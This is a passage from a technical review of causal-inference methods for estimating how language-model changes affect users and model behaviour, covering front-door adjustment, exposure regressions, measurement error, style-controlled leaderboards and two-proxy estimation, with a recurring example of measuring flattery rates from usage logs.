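and adds it to each cheap rating. Zhang and colleagues treat the type of evaluation as the treatment, so Δ(q) is a causal effect that standard methods can estimate. Both kinds of evaluation must cover similar queries, since a correction learned from medical questions may not suit programming.

Expert grades also measure something different from user ratings. Experts can judge whether a summary is accurate and complete, but not whether it was what a particular reader needed. A developer who cares about users' satisfaction still needs users' ratings.

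### Randomness already in the log

Under Jin and Syrgkanis's graph, identification is possible without a randomized experiment when both models can produce the same outputs, although they write that it is impossible however large the log. In the summary example, chance decided whether a reader got a short or a long summary from their chosen model, so there was a small natural experiment among each model's users.

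Among people who chose the new model, short summaries got 78% approval and long ones 62%. Among people who chose the old model, short summaries got 42% and long ones 68%. Each group made half of the requests, so the correct scores for all readers are the simple averages, (78 + 42) / 2 = 60% for short summaries and (62 + 68) / 2 = 65% for long ones. Weighting these scores by each model's mix of short and long summaries gives the correct effect of −4 points.

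This calculation is an instance of the front-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl introduced in the 1990s. In general,

r*(x, m) = Σₐ P(A = a | X = x) · E[Y | X = x, A = a, M = m].

The front-door adjustment weights the two groups by their share of all requests. The failed adjustment instead pooled all ratings of short summaries, which gave 90% of the weight to people who chose the new model, because that model wrote most of those summaries.

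The estimate still requires the complete context, the absence of the two connections in the graph, and overlap in the outputs. Two language models almost never write the same long text, so an analyst has to group outputs by features such as length or tone. Short summaries from the new and old models may differ in ways that those features don't capture, and the estimate could then be wrong.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) develops a more careful way to use such randomness. For each request, the developer saves the answer the user saw, at least one other answer the same system could have given, and their relative probabilities. In the simplest case, the system writes two answers and shows one at random. The analyst then takes the pairs with one short and one long answer and compares users who saw the short one with users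 who saw the long one. The answer shown was picked at random from the pair, even though hidden traits may have influenced which pair the system wrote.

If the model's provider reports the probability of its answers, this takes two requests instead of one, and the second can be made later. Otherwise, the developer can save the full input and generate several more answers from it to estimate how often the model gives a short one. The analyst does not need to record all the relevant features of users or answers. The estimated effect of brevity includes the effect of whatever tends to accompany it, such as a blunter tone, because the system produces them together.

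Athey and colleagues estimate the effect of one feature of the output, whereas a training intervention may change many features at once. With their method, a developer could find that users dislike the new model's shorter outputs, but would still need to account for everything else that changed.

### When a router makes the choice

In many products, software chooses the model. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) trained routers on logs that contain only one model's answer to each query (*Causal LLM Routing*). They assume unconfoundedness given the query's recorded features.

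They tested this on SPROUT, a set of 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 models. To imitate a usage log, they kept only one model's answer to each prompt, and they used embeddings of the prompts as features. When cost did not matter, a router that ignored how the log was produced scored 66.9. A simple adjustment that predicted each model's performance from the embeddings scored 83.3, and the best of their own methods scored 85.0. A router trained on all 13 answers to every prompt scored 86.0.

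The result is more encouraging for routing than for measuring effects. In the simulated log, a model was more likely to be chosen for a prompt if it was accurate on that prompt. An embedding only partly predicts this accuracy, so the simulation violates the assumption of no hidden confounding. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, a model that would answer correctly was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that would not. A model that can answer 50% of some type of prompt correctly would then appear from the log to answer about 73% correctly, and a model that can answer 70% would appear to answer about 86%. The router would still choose the better model, but a true difference of 20 points would appear as 13.

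Frauen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that accounting for past choices can substantially improve routing. They leave open whether adjusting for the prompt and logged context is enough when a router sends harder queries to a larger model. If the router uses only the stored prompt and context, adjusting for them is enough wherever similar queries sometimes go to different models. If it also uses signals that the company later discards, such as a user's failed attempts a few minutes earlier, queries that look equally hard in the log may not be. The company can fix this by storing those signals, but it can't do the same when users choose the model themselves, because part of what they know about their task never reaches its systems.

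## Past usage as a proxy when everyone is updated at once

When a company replaces a model for all its users on the same day, the release date determines which model they use, not the users or a router. The two models are never in use at the same time, so an analyst can't adjust for the date. Marketing, press coverage and the season often change along with the model, which also weakens developers' before-and-after reports.

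A company could keep a random group of users on the old model, but few do so for long. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a survey of practice at large platforms, cites evidence from 13 organisations that most experiments run for two weeks or less.

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) describes a method from Google that needs no such group. It uses the fact that an update improves some skills more than others. A programmer and a novelist who use the same version therefore experience different quality, and their past usage shows which tasks they rely on.

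### Measuring each user's exposure

The method first gives each user an exposure score, the average quality of the model on that user's tasks:

Qᵢₜ = Σ_c wᵢ_c q_c,ᵥ₍ₜ₎.

Here wᵢ_c is the share of user i's past usage in task category c, and q_c,ᵥ₍ₜ₎ is the quality rating for that category under the version in use in week t. Tribbia takes the shares from the first seven weeks of data and then freezes them. In Tribbia's simulated data, the rating for coding rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the rating for creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. For two users who do only these tasks, the scores would be:

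| User | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% writing | 3.36 | 4.28 | 0.92 |
| 20% coding, 80% writing | 2.93 | 3.90 | 0.97 |

Tribbia then subtracts the average exposure of everyone on the same version, which leaves the centred exposure, Qᶜ. The coder is above average in both periods, although the writer gained slightly more from the update. The estimate therefore depends largely on lasting differences between coders and writers, and much less on who gained more from the update. If every task improved by the same amount, nobody's centred exposure would change.

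The result is thus the effect of one point of quality. To get the effect of a release, a developer would have to multiply this effect by the average gain in quality and assume that an improvement over time affects people the same way as a difference in quality between tasks.

### The regression and its assumptions

Tribbia's main outcome is whether a user is active. The regression is

logit P(Yᵢₜ = 1) = s(Qᶜᵢₜ) + Vᵥ₍ₜ₎ + r(t) + uᵢ + δ·Xᵢ.

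- s is a smooth curve that describes the effect of exposure. In the simplest version it is a straight line.
- V is a separate level for each version. It absorbs whatever affected all users of that version equally, including publicity and the average improvement in the model.
- r(t) is a smooth trend over the weeks.
- uᵢ is the user's general tendency to be active.
- Xᵢ holds the user's subscription type and initial engagement.

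The central assumption is Yᵢₜ(q) ⫫ Qᶜᵢₜ | V, X, where Yᵢₜ(q) is the engagement the user would show at exposure q. This means that among users with the same version, subscription and initial engagement, the task mix can be related to engagement only through the model's quality.

Tribbia notes that the assumption fails if software engineers' engagement grows faster than creative writers' for other reasons, such as a launch campaign aimed at engineers. The version term would not absorb this effect, because the campaign would raise engineers' activity relative to writers'. The uᵢ term would not remove lasting differences between the groups either, because the model treats it as unrelated to the task mix.

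### Results on simulated releases

Tribbia simulated 100,000 users over 26 weeks and three versions, with a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds of being active, and fitted the model to 2,000 of those users.

| Method | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Frozen usage, straight line | 0.867 (0.770–0.964) |
| Frozen usage, smooth curve | 0.808 |
| Frozen usage, resampling users | 0.876 (0.788–0.955) |
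| The same, corrected for measurement error | 1.017 (0.915–1.109) |
| No version controls | 0.629 |
| Current instead of frozen usage | 0.616 |
| Changes within each user | 0.690 to 0.779 |

The method therefore recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect before correction, compared with 63% without version controls and 62% with current usage. When Tribbia shuffled the exposure scores among users, the apparent effect disappeared. The method also found no significant effect on the number of prompts, which did not depend on quality in the simulation.

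Tribbia tested the method only on simulated data and names real-world use as the next step. The simulation shows that the estimator works reasonably well when users behave as it assumes, but it does not show whether coders and writers at a real company are comparable.

One possible check on real data is to test whether the next version's quality ratings appear to affect engagement measured before that version existed. They should have no effect of their own. This check was useless in the simulation because every skill kept improving, so the next version's exposure scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the current ones. It would be more informative for a release that improved some skills and worsened others.

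### If the outcome were behaviour

A developer who wants to know how training changed the model's behaviour can't simply replace engagement with flattery in this regression. Suppose the new model flatters in 20% of answers to requests for personal advice and 5% of answers about code. A user who asks for both equally often gets flattery in 12.5% of answers. If the developer used those two rates as the quality ratings, this user's exposure would also be 12.5%, so the slope would be close to 1 whatever the training did. The regression could only test whether rates measured offline also hold in real use.

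For behaviour, the developer would need to measure how strongly the training targeted each kind of task, and would compare the changes in behaviour across tasks. Suppose flattery falls by 12 points in personal advice, which the training targeted, and by 4 points in coding, which it did not. If a stricter grader caused the fall in coding, subtracting those 4 points gives the correct effect on advice, 8 points. But if the training also reduced flattery in coding, the effect on advice is 12 points and the subtraction understates it by a third. Where the behaviour depends only on the recorded input, the developer can measure the effect more directly by replaying stored prompts on both models.

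### Why noisy usage shrinks the estimate

A few weeks of usage give only a rough picture of someone's usual tasks. Let Q now be the user's true exposure and W = Q + ε the measured one, where ε is random noise unrelated to Q or to the outcome. If the outcome rises by β for each unit of Q, a linear regression on W has the slope

Cov(Y, W) / Var(W) = β · Var(Q) / [Var(Q) + Var(ε)] = βλ.

The noise adds to the variance of W but not to its covariance with Y, so the slope shrinks. The factor λ, called the reliability, is the share of the variance in W that comes from true exposure. Some of the people with the highest measured coding share just had an unusual few weeks. Their true exposure is closer to the average, and so is their engagement.

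Dividing the estimate by λ reverses the shrinkage. An analyst can estimate λ by measuring usage twice because, if usage itself is stable, the correlation between two measurements with independent noise equals λ. Tribbia compared people's task shares in the first seven weeks with their shares under later versions and found an average correlation of 0.861. The corrected estimate is 0.876 / 0.861 = 1.017. As the formula implies, a longer record shrinks the estimate less. Three weeks of past usage recovered 79% of the effect, and seven weeks recovered 87%.

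But the correlation across releases also falls if people change their tasks in response to the new model. The estimated λ is then too low and the correction too large. For real data, Tribbia recommends splitting the period before the release into two halves instead. If the halves correlate at ρ, the reliability of the whole period is 2ρ/(1 + ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 gives 0.86.

The correction also depends on the kind of noise. For session length, the uncorrected estimate was 0.396 against a true value of 0.400, and the correction moved it to 0.459. Tribbia attributes this to Berkson error, in which the true value scatters around the measured one (Q = W + ε, with ε unrelated to W). In a linear regression, Berkson error causes no shrinkage.

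This makes the 1.017 less impressive, because both outcomes used the same measure of exposure. If the noise was Berkson noise, the shrinkage for active days came from the logistic model's curvature, and dividing by 0.861 was about right only by luck. Even for ordinary noise, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that the formula is only approximate in logistic regression.

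### Noise in a proxy for a confounder

The shrinkage rule applies to noise in the cause under study. Noise in a proxy for a confounder can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the treatment A and the hidden context U each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the outcome is βA + γU plus chance. Adjusting for a noisy proxy of U with reliability λ gives

β + γρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

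The remaining bias has the same sign as γρ. With β = 0.10, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.21 if ρ is 0.4 and −0.01 if ρ is −0.4. Dividing these wrong estimates by the reliability would only double them, to 0.42 and −0.02.

Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Random measurement error*, using the records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease. They estimated the effect of systolic blood pressure on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Adding random noise to systolic pressure or to one confounder, diastolic pressure, shrank the estimate, but adding noise to another confounder, the ratio of blood pressure at the ankle to that in the arm, inflated the estimate.

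Past usage can be a measure of exposure, in which case it needs a correction like Tribbia's. It can also be a proxy for a user's hidden purpose, but then it leaves residual confounding that no single division can remove. Both problems arise in Tribbia's regression if initial engagement is a noisy measure of how committed a user is.

### Features the new model has already changed

Tribbia fixes usage at its level before the update because people may move towards the tasks that a new model does better. If they do, current usage is a post-treatment feature. Using it lowered the estimate from 0.867 to 0.616.

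People also change how they write requests. In the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, participants with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of participants with DALL-E 2, and the gap grew with practice. The longer prompts gave no significant benefit when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2. An analyst who compared only prompts of equal length would compare unusually thorough DALL-E 2 users with ordinary DALL-E 3 users, even though random assignment had made the two groups alike.

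The same thing happens in logs of long conversations. Suppose each model starts 1,000 conversations, half about easy problems and half about hard ones. At the tenth turn, both models make errors in 5% of the easy conversations and 20% of the hard ones. With the old model, 80% of both kinds reach the tenth turn, so its error rate there is 12.5%. The new model solves most easy problems sooner, so only 20% of the easy conversations reach the tenth turn, along with 80% of the hard ones, and its error rate there is 17%. The new model looks worse because it solves more easy problems early, which leaves a larger share of hard ones at the tenth turn. Randomly assigning users to the models would not prevent this.

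Arena, a website that ranks models using users' votes and session records, removed two such errors from its scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), its "steerability" score had counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Since September 2026 the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. Arena's score for recovering from command-line errors had ignored sessions without errors. In October Arena replaced it with the number of failures per call.

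Earlier turns are safe to adjust for if they were complete before the models being compared entered the conversation. Arena converts some ordinary chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. It found that a model has an advantage if its developer also made the model that wrote the earlier turns, and it now adjusts for this.

Refusals can mislead in a similar way. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested several versions of a model on questions about social groups that lacked the information needed to answer them. After safety training, stereotyped answers fell from 17% to 7% of all questions. Among the questions the model did answer, however, their share rose from 86% to 93%, because the training changed which questions the model answered. It turned 827 of 1,397 stereotyped answers into abstentions and produced only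 11 new stereotyped answers on questions the model had previously declined.

### Rankings adjusted for answer style

Some widely used rankings adjust for post-treatment features on purpose. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control" to Arena in 2024. Arena's users vote for one of two anonymous answers, and the adjusted ranking assumes that

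P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σₖ γₖzₖ).

In this formula, A and B are two models, β is a model's strength, each zₖ is a difference in style between the two answers, and σ converts the total into a probability. The style features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. When these were included, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

An answer's length is a mediator, a step through which the model affects the vote. Li and colleagues call it a confounder, but length can't influence which model wrote the answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as a mediator and estimates how often an automatic judge would prefer a model's answers if those answers were as long as a baseline's. This adjustment made the benchmark harder to game. Telling one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between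 23% and 64% without the adjustment, but only between 42% and 52% with it.

Adjusting for answer length estimates the model's effect at a fixed length, but users experience the total effect. If training makes answers more complete and therefore longer, the adjustment removes part of the improvement. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. Adjusting for positive tone could remove much of the flattery that a developer is studying.

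Even the effect at a fixed length is hard to estimate, because a hidden factor may influence both length and votes. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, adjusted a French ranking of 116 models for formatting, length and language. The adjustment moved 36 models by ten places or more, but comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the original and adjusted rankings.

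Han's study shows how badly the adjustment can fail for a training intervention. Training the Korean model to write in a shorter, plainer style cut the typical answer from more than 1,300 characters to about 150 and lowered the rate of expected investment warnings by about 22 percentage points. When Han adjusted for length in a regression, the estimated effect of the training changed sign.

Han then told the original and retrained models to write answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The models showed no clear difference in warnings at the two shorter lengths, and the retrained model was 3 to 5 points lower at the two longer ones. These figures need some caution because the stored records can't confirm which model produced each set of answers. If they are right, a developer who reported only the comparison at equal length would conclude that the training had barely affected the warnings,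 although people using the retrained model would see far fewer of them.

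## Two proxies drawn from text

Adjusting for one noisy proxy of the hidden context leaves some bias. The two-proxy method, also called proximal causal inference, uses a second proxy to remove it. Miao and colleagues gave the general proof that this recovers the exact effect without a record of the confounder, if the two proxies meet strict conditions. Suitable pairs are hard to find among ordinary logged features, so researchers have started to extract them from text.

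### How a second proxy removes the bias

The two proxies have different roles. As *ProximalFM* (2026) describes them, both carry information about the hidden context U, but one (Z) may also be directly related to the treatment and the other (W) may directly shape the outcome. When comparing two language models, the proxies must meet three conditions:

- W ⫫ A | U: once U is fixed, W does not depend on which model served the use.
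- Z ⫫ Y | A, U: once U and the model are fixed, Z is unrelated to the model's behaviour.
- Z ⫫ W | U: the two proxies have nothing in common except U.

Other logged features can be held fixed throughout. Together with U, they must account for all the confounding.

The analyst then looks for a bridge function, h(W, a), that satisfies

E[Y | Z, A = a] = E[h(W, a) | Z, A = a]

for each model a and each value of Z. The function turns W into a score whose average equals the flattery rate in every group that the analyst can form from Z and the model. Under the three conditions, the average score also equals the flattery rate within each hidden context. Averaging h(W, a) over all uses therefore gives the flattery rate that model a would have if it served everyone.

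The method also needs completeness, which means roughly that the proxies vary with every difference in U that matters. If U has three values, such as wanting reassurance, criticism or facts, a yes-or-no label is too coarse, because each proxy needs at least as many categories as U.

In the flattery example, suppose Z and W each match U in 80% of uses, with independent errors. A large log would show the following rates.

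| Model | Z | Share of uses with W = 1 | Flattery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 76.5% | 28.6% |
| New | 0 | 50.0% | 18.0% |
| Old | 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Old | 0 | 23.5% | 11.8% |

For the new model, the bridge equation becomes two equations with two unknowns:

0.765 h(1) + 0.235 h(0) = 28.6

0.5 h(1) + 0.5 h(0) = 18

The solution is h(1) = 38 and h(0) = −2. The same calculation for the old model gives 50 and 0. Since W equals 1 in half of all uses, the averages are 18 for the new model and 25 for the old one. The estimated effect is −7 points, which equals the true effect. Ordinary adjustment for the same two proxies gives +1.6 points.

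Because h exaggerates the difference between the two values of W to cancel out W's errors, it can be −2% even though a flattery rate can't. Among people who want reassurance, W equals 1 in 80% of uses, so h averages 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × (−2) = 30, the new model's true flattery rate for them. Among everyone else, h averages 0.2 × 38 + 0.8 × (−2) = 6, which is also the true rate.

The table suggests a more intuitive explanation. W equals 1 in half of all uses, and also in half of the new model's uses with Z = 0. That group therefore has the same mix of people as the whole log, and its flattery rate of 18% is the one we want. For the old model, the group with the right mix is Z = 1, with a rate of 25%. When no group has exactly the right mix, the method combines the two groups. According to a formula by Miao and colleagues, the group with Z = 1 gets the weight

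[P(W = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0, a)] / [P(W = 1 | Z = 1, a) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0, a)],

and the group with Z = 0 gets the rest.

The two-proxy estimate removes the bias but is less precise. With 1,000 uses, its standard error is about 4.8 points, compared with 2.7 for ordinary adjustment for W alone. The analyst would need several thousand uses to be reasonably sure that the new model flatters less.

### What happens when the conditions fail

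The estimate can be wrong if the analyst takes W from the user's reply to the answer and the new model calms people down, so that fewer seem to want reassurance. It can also be wrong if W sometimes repeats Z because both come from the same evidence. The table shows how such failures change the estimate in the flattery example, where the true value is −7 and the raw comparison gives +9.2.

| Failure | Two-proxy estimate |
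|---|---|
| None | −7.0 |
| New model lowers the share with W = 1 by 10 points in both contexts | −2.5 |
| New model lowers it by 20 points | +2.0 |
| W repeats Z in a quarter of uses | −0.4 |
| W repeats Z in half of uses | +2.4 |
| W always repeats Z | +4.9 |

If W always repeats Z, the bridge equation reduces to ordinary adjustment for a single proxy, so the result is again +4.9. Some of these estimates are worse than the +1.6 from ordinary adjustment, so the two-proxy method can be worse than ordinary adjustment when its conditions fail.

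If the proxies are weak, the estimate can take almost any value, because the denominator in the weighting formula is close to zero. The denominator measures how much W varies with Z among one model's uses. In the example it is 26 percentage points. If both proxies matched U in only 55% of uses, it would fall to 0.6 points, and chance alone would typically change it by 4 or 5 points in a log of 1,000 uses.

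An analyst can check for weakness because the denominator involves only recorded features. For two-valued proxies, Miao and colleagues point out that it is enough to verify that Z and W are correlated within each treatment group. But the analyst can't tell from this check whether U has only two values.

*Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) calls the method "no panacea" and recommends testing how sensitive its estimates are to violations of its assumptions.

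### Labels from two separate texts

To find valid pairs, Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, turned to doctors' notes. Their method works as follows:

1. For each patient, the analyst selects two separate pieces of text that doctors or nurses wrote before the treatment, such as a nursing note and a report on a heart scan.
2. One language model reads the first text and answers whether the patient is likely to have the unrecorded condition. Its answer, yes or no, is one proxy.
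3. A different language model answers the same question from the second text, which gives the other proxy.
4. The analyst measures how strongly the two answers are associated, and stops if the association is implausibly weak or strong.
5. Otherwise, a regression predicts W from Z, the treatment and the recorded features. A second regression predicts the outcome from the treatment, the predicted W and the recorded features. The coefficient of the treatment is the estimated effect.

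No one has to label any texts by hand. The two regressions assume that the relationships are linear and that the treatment effect is the same for every value of U. The flattery example violates the second assumption, but the shortcut still gives −7 because the example is symmetrical.

Using one text for both labels fails because details unrelated to U can affect both. Suppose a user who doesn't need reassurance writes "I'm terrified of this spreadsheet" as a joke. Two language models may both mislabel the user as wanting reassurance. Their errors then coincide, so W partly repeats Z. If the labels came from two separate messages, the joke would affect only one of them.

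Chen and colleagues first tested this on simulated data in which the true effect was 1.3 and each "text" was a set of four numbers.

| How the labels were made | Estimate (95% interval) | Odds ratio between the labels |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, two texts | 1.304 (1.209–1.394) | 1.35–1.42 |
| Two classifiers, two texts | 1.343 (1.273–1.425) | 1.82–1.94 |
| Two classifiers, same text | 1.407 (1.376–1.479) | 7.9–8.4 |
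| One classifier, same text | 1.430 (1.405–1.495) | About 10¹⁶ |

With two texts, both intervals contained the true effect. With one text, neither did.

The more realistic test used notes and diagnoses from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The true effect was again 1.3. The researchers hid one diagnosis at a time and had two open language models, Flan-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, infer it from the notes. Only two of the eight combinations of diagnosis and notes passed the check in step 4: heart failure inferred from heart scans and nursing notes, and coronary artery disease inferred from heart scans and radiology reports. Both gave estimates with little bias and intervals that contained the true effect. Most of the rejected combinations gave biased estimates, as did ordinary adjustment for one of the labels.

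The labels that passed were not very accurate. For heart failure, OLMo was right for 59% of patients, although answering "no" every time would have been right for 65%. This inaccuracy was acceptable because the method requires labels that are related to the diagnosis, even if they are often wrong.

For high blood pressure, the labels were hardly related to the diagnosis. They were right 49% and 52% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The estimates were far from 1.3.

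Using a single language model to label both texts made the estimates worse, although in theory it could work. Because the diagnoses were known, the researchers could measure how strongly the two labels for heart failure were associated after accounting for the diagnosis and the recorded features. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if there were no remaining association, was 2.07 when Flan-T5 produced both labels and 1.16 when two different models were used. The researchers suspect that Flan-T5 relied too heavily on its training and gave similar answers whatever the notes contained.

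Nobody has compared this method with an experiment. Chen and colleagues looked for a suitable randomized trial and could not find one.

### What the odds-ratio check can miss

The check in step 4 uses the odds ratio between the two labels, holding the recorded features fixed. This ratio is the odds of W = 1 when Z = 1, divided by the odds of W = 1 when Z = 0. If it is 1 or lower, at least one label probably carries no information about U. If it is very high, the labels probably share something besides U. Chen and colleagues accepted a pair only if the whole 95% interval lay between 1 and 2, but let analysts choose the upper limit for their own data.

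The valid pair in the flattery example has an odds ratio of 4.5, so a limit of 2 would have rejected it. Accurate labels often agree because both are right. With two equally common contexts and equally accurate labels, a perfectly valid pair exceeds the limit once each label is right more than about 71% of the time.

The check can also accept a bad pair. Suppose each label matches U in only 60% of uses, and W repeats Z in just 5% of uses. The odds ratio is 1.4, so the pair passes easily in a large log, but the two-proxy estimate is +3.6 points instead of −7. U produces little association between weak labels, so even a small amount of shared error outweighs it. A developer should therefore base the upper limit on the labels' likely accuracy, which could be estimated, for example, by asking a sample of users what they wanted. A limit suited to 60% accuracy, about 1.2 in this example, would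 have rejected this pair.

### Formulas for the remaining bias

In *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions*, Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2024) worked out how wrong the estimate can be when the hidden context has several parts. Their formulas assume linear relationships but describe two situations that are likely in usage logs.

In one, the proxies track only part of the hidden context. The labels might show that someone generally wants reassurance but not that today's question is urgent. The method then removes the bias from the tracked part and leaves the bias from the untracked part, which is proportional to how strongly that part affects the outcome. As with adjustment for text, this can increase the total bias if the two biases had been offsetting each other.

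In the other case, something unrelated to the choice of model or the outcome, such as writing style, affects both proxies. If style and the wish for reassurance both make the labels agree more often, the two-proxy estimate is still less biased than the raw comparison, provided the effect of the treatment does not depend on U. But if style raises one label and lowers the other, it can cancel the association that the method depends on, and the bias can grow without limit.

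Cobzaru and colleagues applied their formulas to a study of 5,735 intensive care patients, 2,184 of whom received a heart catheter. Previous researchers had used early blood measurements as proxies and estimated that the catheter shortened survival within the first 30 days by 0.94 to 2.65 days (95% interval). Cobzaru and colleagues simulated about five hidden confounders on average, many of which the proxies did not capture. The interval barely changed when the hidden confounders were related to the patients' other recorded features, but it widened when they were unrelated, in one case to between 2.79 days lost and 0.55 days gained.

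A developer who uses the two-proxy method should also adjust for the ordinary features in a log, such as the product, the account's earlier use and the current prompt, because these may capture confounders that both proxies miss.

### Methods that do not assign roles

An analyst rarely knows which feature can serve as Z and which as W. Kottler and Cochran (2026), in *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research*, avoid the choice by using factor analysis. This technique assumes that each proxy is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus its own independent noise. The analyst fits the factor model to the proxies, the treatment and the recorded features, then uses it to estimate each patient's hidden factors. An ordinary regression then predicts the outcome from the treatment, the estimated factors and their interaction.

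In simulations where the assumptions held, the method worked best with at least three proxies for each hidden factor. It also remained accurate when the outcome depended on the square of the hidden factor, even though the regression left out that squared term. It was biased when the supposed proxies were actually direct confounders or instruments. With a yes-or-no treatment, such as a choice between two language models, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

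Kottler and Cochran then studied 7,081 emergency visits by people aged 65 and over with chest pain. They asked whether admitting these patients to hospital changed their risk of readmission or death within 30 days.

| Method | Estimated change in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison | +11.3 |
| Linear regression on the proxies | +7.4 |
| Two-proxy method, across all even splits of the proxies | +4.4 to +17.2 |
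| Factor analysis and regression | −2.1 (−19.2 to +10.9) |

The two-proxy results show the risk of assigning proxy roles arbitrarily, since the choice of split alone changed the estimate by a factor of four. Kottler and Cochran consider their negative estimate more realistic because it fits earlier research and clinical expectations, but its interval is wide enough to include the linear regression result. One of the eight proxies was total treatment time, which averaged 7 hours for admitted patients and 14 for those sent home. If the decision to admit affected how long treatment lasted, this proxy was a post-treatment feature. Kottler and Cochran acknowledge that validating the estimate would require a randomized trial.

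Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, turns a familiar balance check into a method of estimation. The analyst divides the proxies into blocks, sets one block aside, and trains a compact summary S of the remaining blocks and the recorded features X. The training looks for a summary that satisfies

(X, held-out block) ⫫ A | S.

Among uses with the same summary S, the recorded features and the held-out block should look similar across the two models. If they do, the analyst adjusts for S in the ordinary way.

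This identifies the effect if the held-out block does not depend on the model given U and the other features, and is informative enough to reveal any imbalance in U that matters for the outcome. The remaining blocks may affect the choice of model, the outcome or both. Jung's algorithm, PROBE, also works when the analyst doesn't know which block is valid. It tries different divisions of the blocks, discards those that fail the balance test, groups the estimates that agree, and returns the median of the largest group. It can fail if the invalid divisions give similar wrong estimates and outnumber the valid ones.

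Proximal balancing would give no answer in the flattery example. Among uses with Z = 1, W equals 1 in 76.5% of the new model's uses and 50% of the old model's, and no summary of Z removes that difference. The two-proxy method finds the correct effect from the same data. Jung proves that neither method's conditions imply the other's, so each can succeed where the other fails. A method that rejects an inadequate set of features is still safer for a developer than one that always returns a number.

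In Jung's simulations, three of five blocks were valid, one affected the treatment and one was misleading. When the proxies were images, PROBE's average error was 0.019 for a true effect of 1, compared with 0.31 for adjusting for everything. This test was easy because a separately trained network had already converted every image into the correct underlying number. On benchmarks that combined real features with simulated proxies and treatments, PROBE was the most accurate method on one dataset and among the three most accurate on two others.

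Jung also bounds the bias when the balance is only approximate:

|bias| ≤ Γ D / [η(1 − η)].

D is the typical amount by which the held-out information changes the predicted probability that the new model served a use, and η is a number such that all propensity scores lie between η and 1 − η. The analyst can estimate D and η from the log, but not Γ, which measures how much an imbalance in the held-out block could affect the outcome. With the rates in the flattery example, Γ would be about 0.25. If η is 0.1, even a D of 0.02 would then allow a bias of up to 5.6 points, almost as large as the effect. The bound is therefore useful only when the held-out block is almost perfectly balanced.

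Other researchers keep the two roles but require less knowledge of which proxies are valid. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) takes a median over candidate proxies and needs more than half of them to be valid. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) needs only a minimum number of valid proxies on the treatment side, without knowing which they are. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) combines many weak versions of Z but still requires a valid W. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) learns both proxies from the recorded features and tests this on synthetic data. Learning the proxies saves work, but it can't produce a valid pair if the log doesn't contain one.

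### Pairs that usage logs could supply

Chen and colleagues suggest that separate social media posts by one person could provide the two proxies. The closest equivalent in a chatbot log is two earlier sessions by the same user, both from before the release. One language model could label the first session for signs that the user wants reassurance, and a different model could label the second.

This pair could fail if both sessions concern the same event, such as a divorce, because they would then share more than the user's general wish for reassurance. Sessions several weeks apart on different subjects are safer. A memory feature can also link the labels directly by carrying text from one session into the next. And earlier sessions reveal only lasting traits, not what the user wants today.

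The product's design determines which role a text can have. If a router used the text to choose the model, the text can serve as Z but not W. If the text was part of the model's input, for example through stored memories, it can serve as W but not Z. The current prompt usually goes to both the router and the model, so it can serve as neither, and the developer should treat it as an ordinary feature to adjust for. Splitting the prompt into two halves does not help, because both halves reach the model and share a topic and mood.

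Where users choose their own model, their past behaviour could supply another pair of proxies. Z could be how often someone previously picked the newest model, and W how often the old model flattered them. Earlier choices are related to the current choice, and earlier flattery reflects how the person tends to ask. The developer would have to calculate W only from sessions with a single model. Otherwise, past choices of model would directly affect past flattery, and the two proxies would be related for reasons other than U.

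A developer can test a candidate pair of proxies on an outcome where the true effect is known. Which model a user received after the release can't have affected answers from before it, when the old model served everyone, so the true effect on those answers is zero. The developer would take both proxies from still earlier sessions and run the same analysis. If it finds a clear effect, the pair is invalid or the proxies miss part of the confounding. A result near zero is encouraging, but it can't rule out problems that began with the release, such as a router that started using account history that day.

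## Training-data features and undisclosed training choices

Hidden variables can come from training as well as from users and products. A developer may want to know which part of the training data caused a behaviour, but retraining a large model without that part is usually too expensive. Outsiders who compare published models often don't know what data they were trained on. Researchers have tried to address both problems using existing models, and some of their study designs would also work on usage logs.

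### Words that occur together

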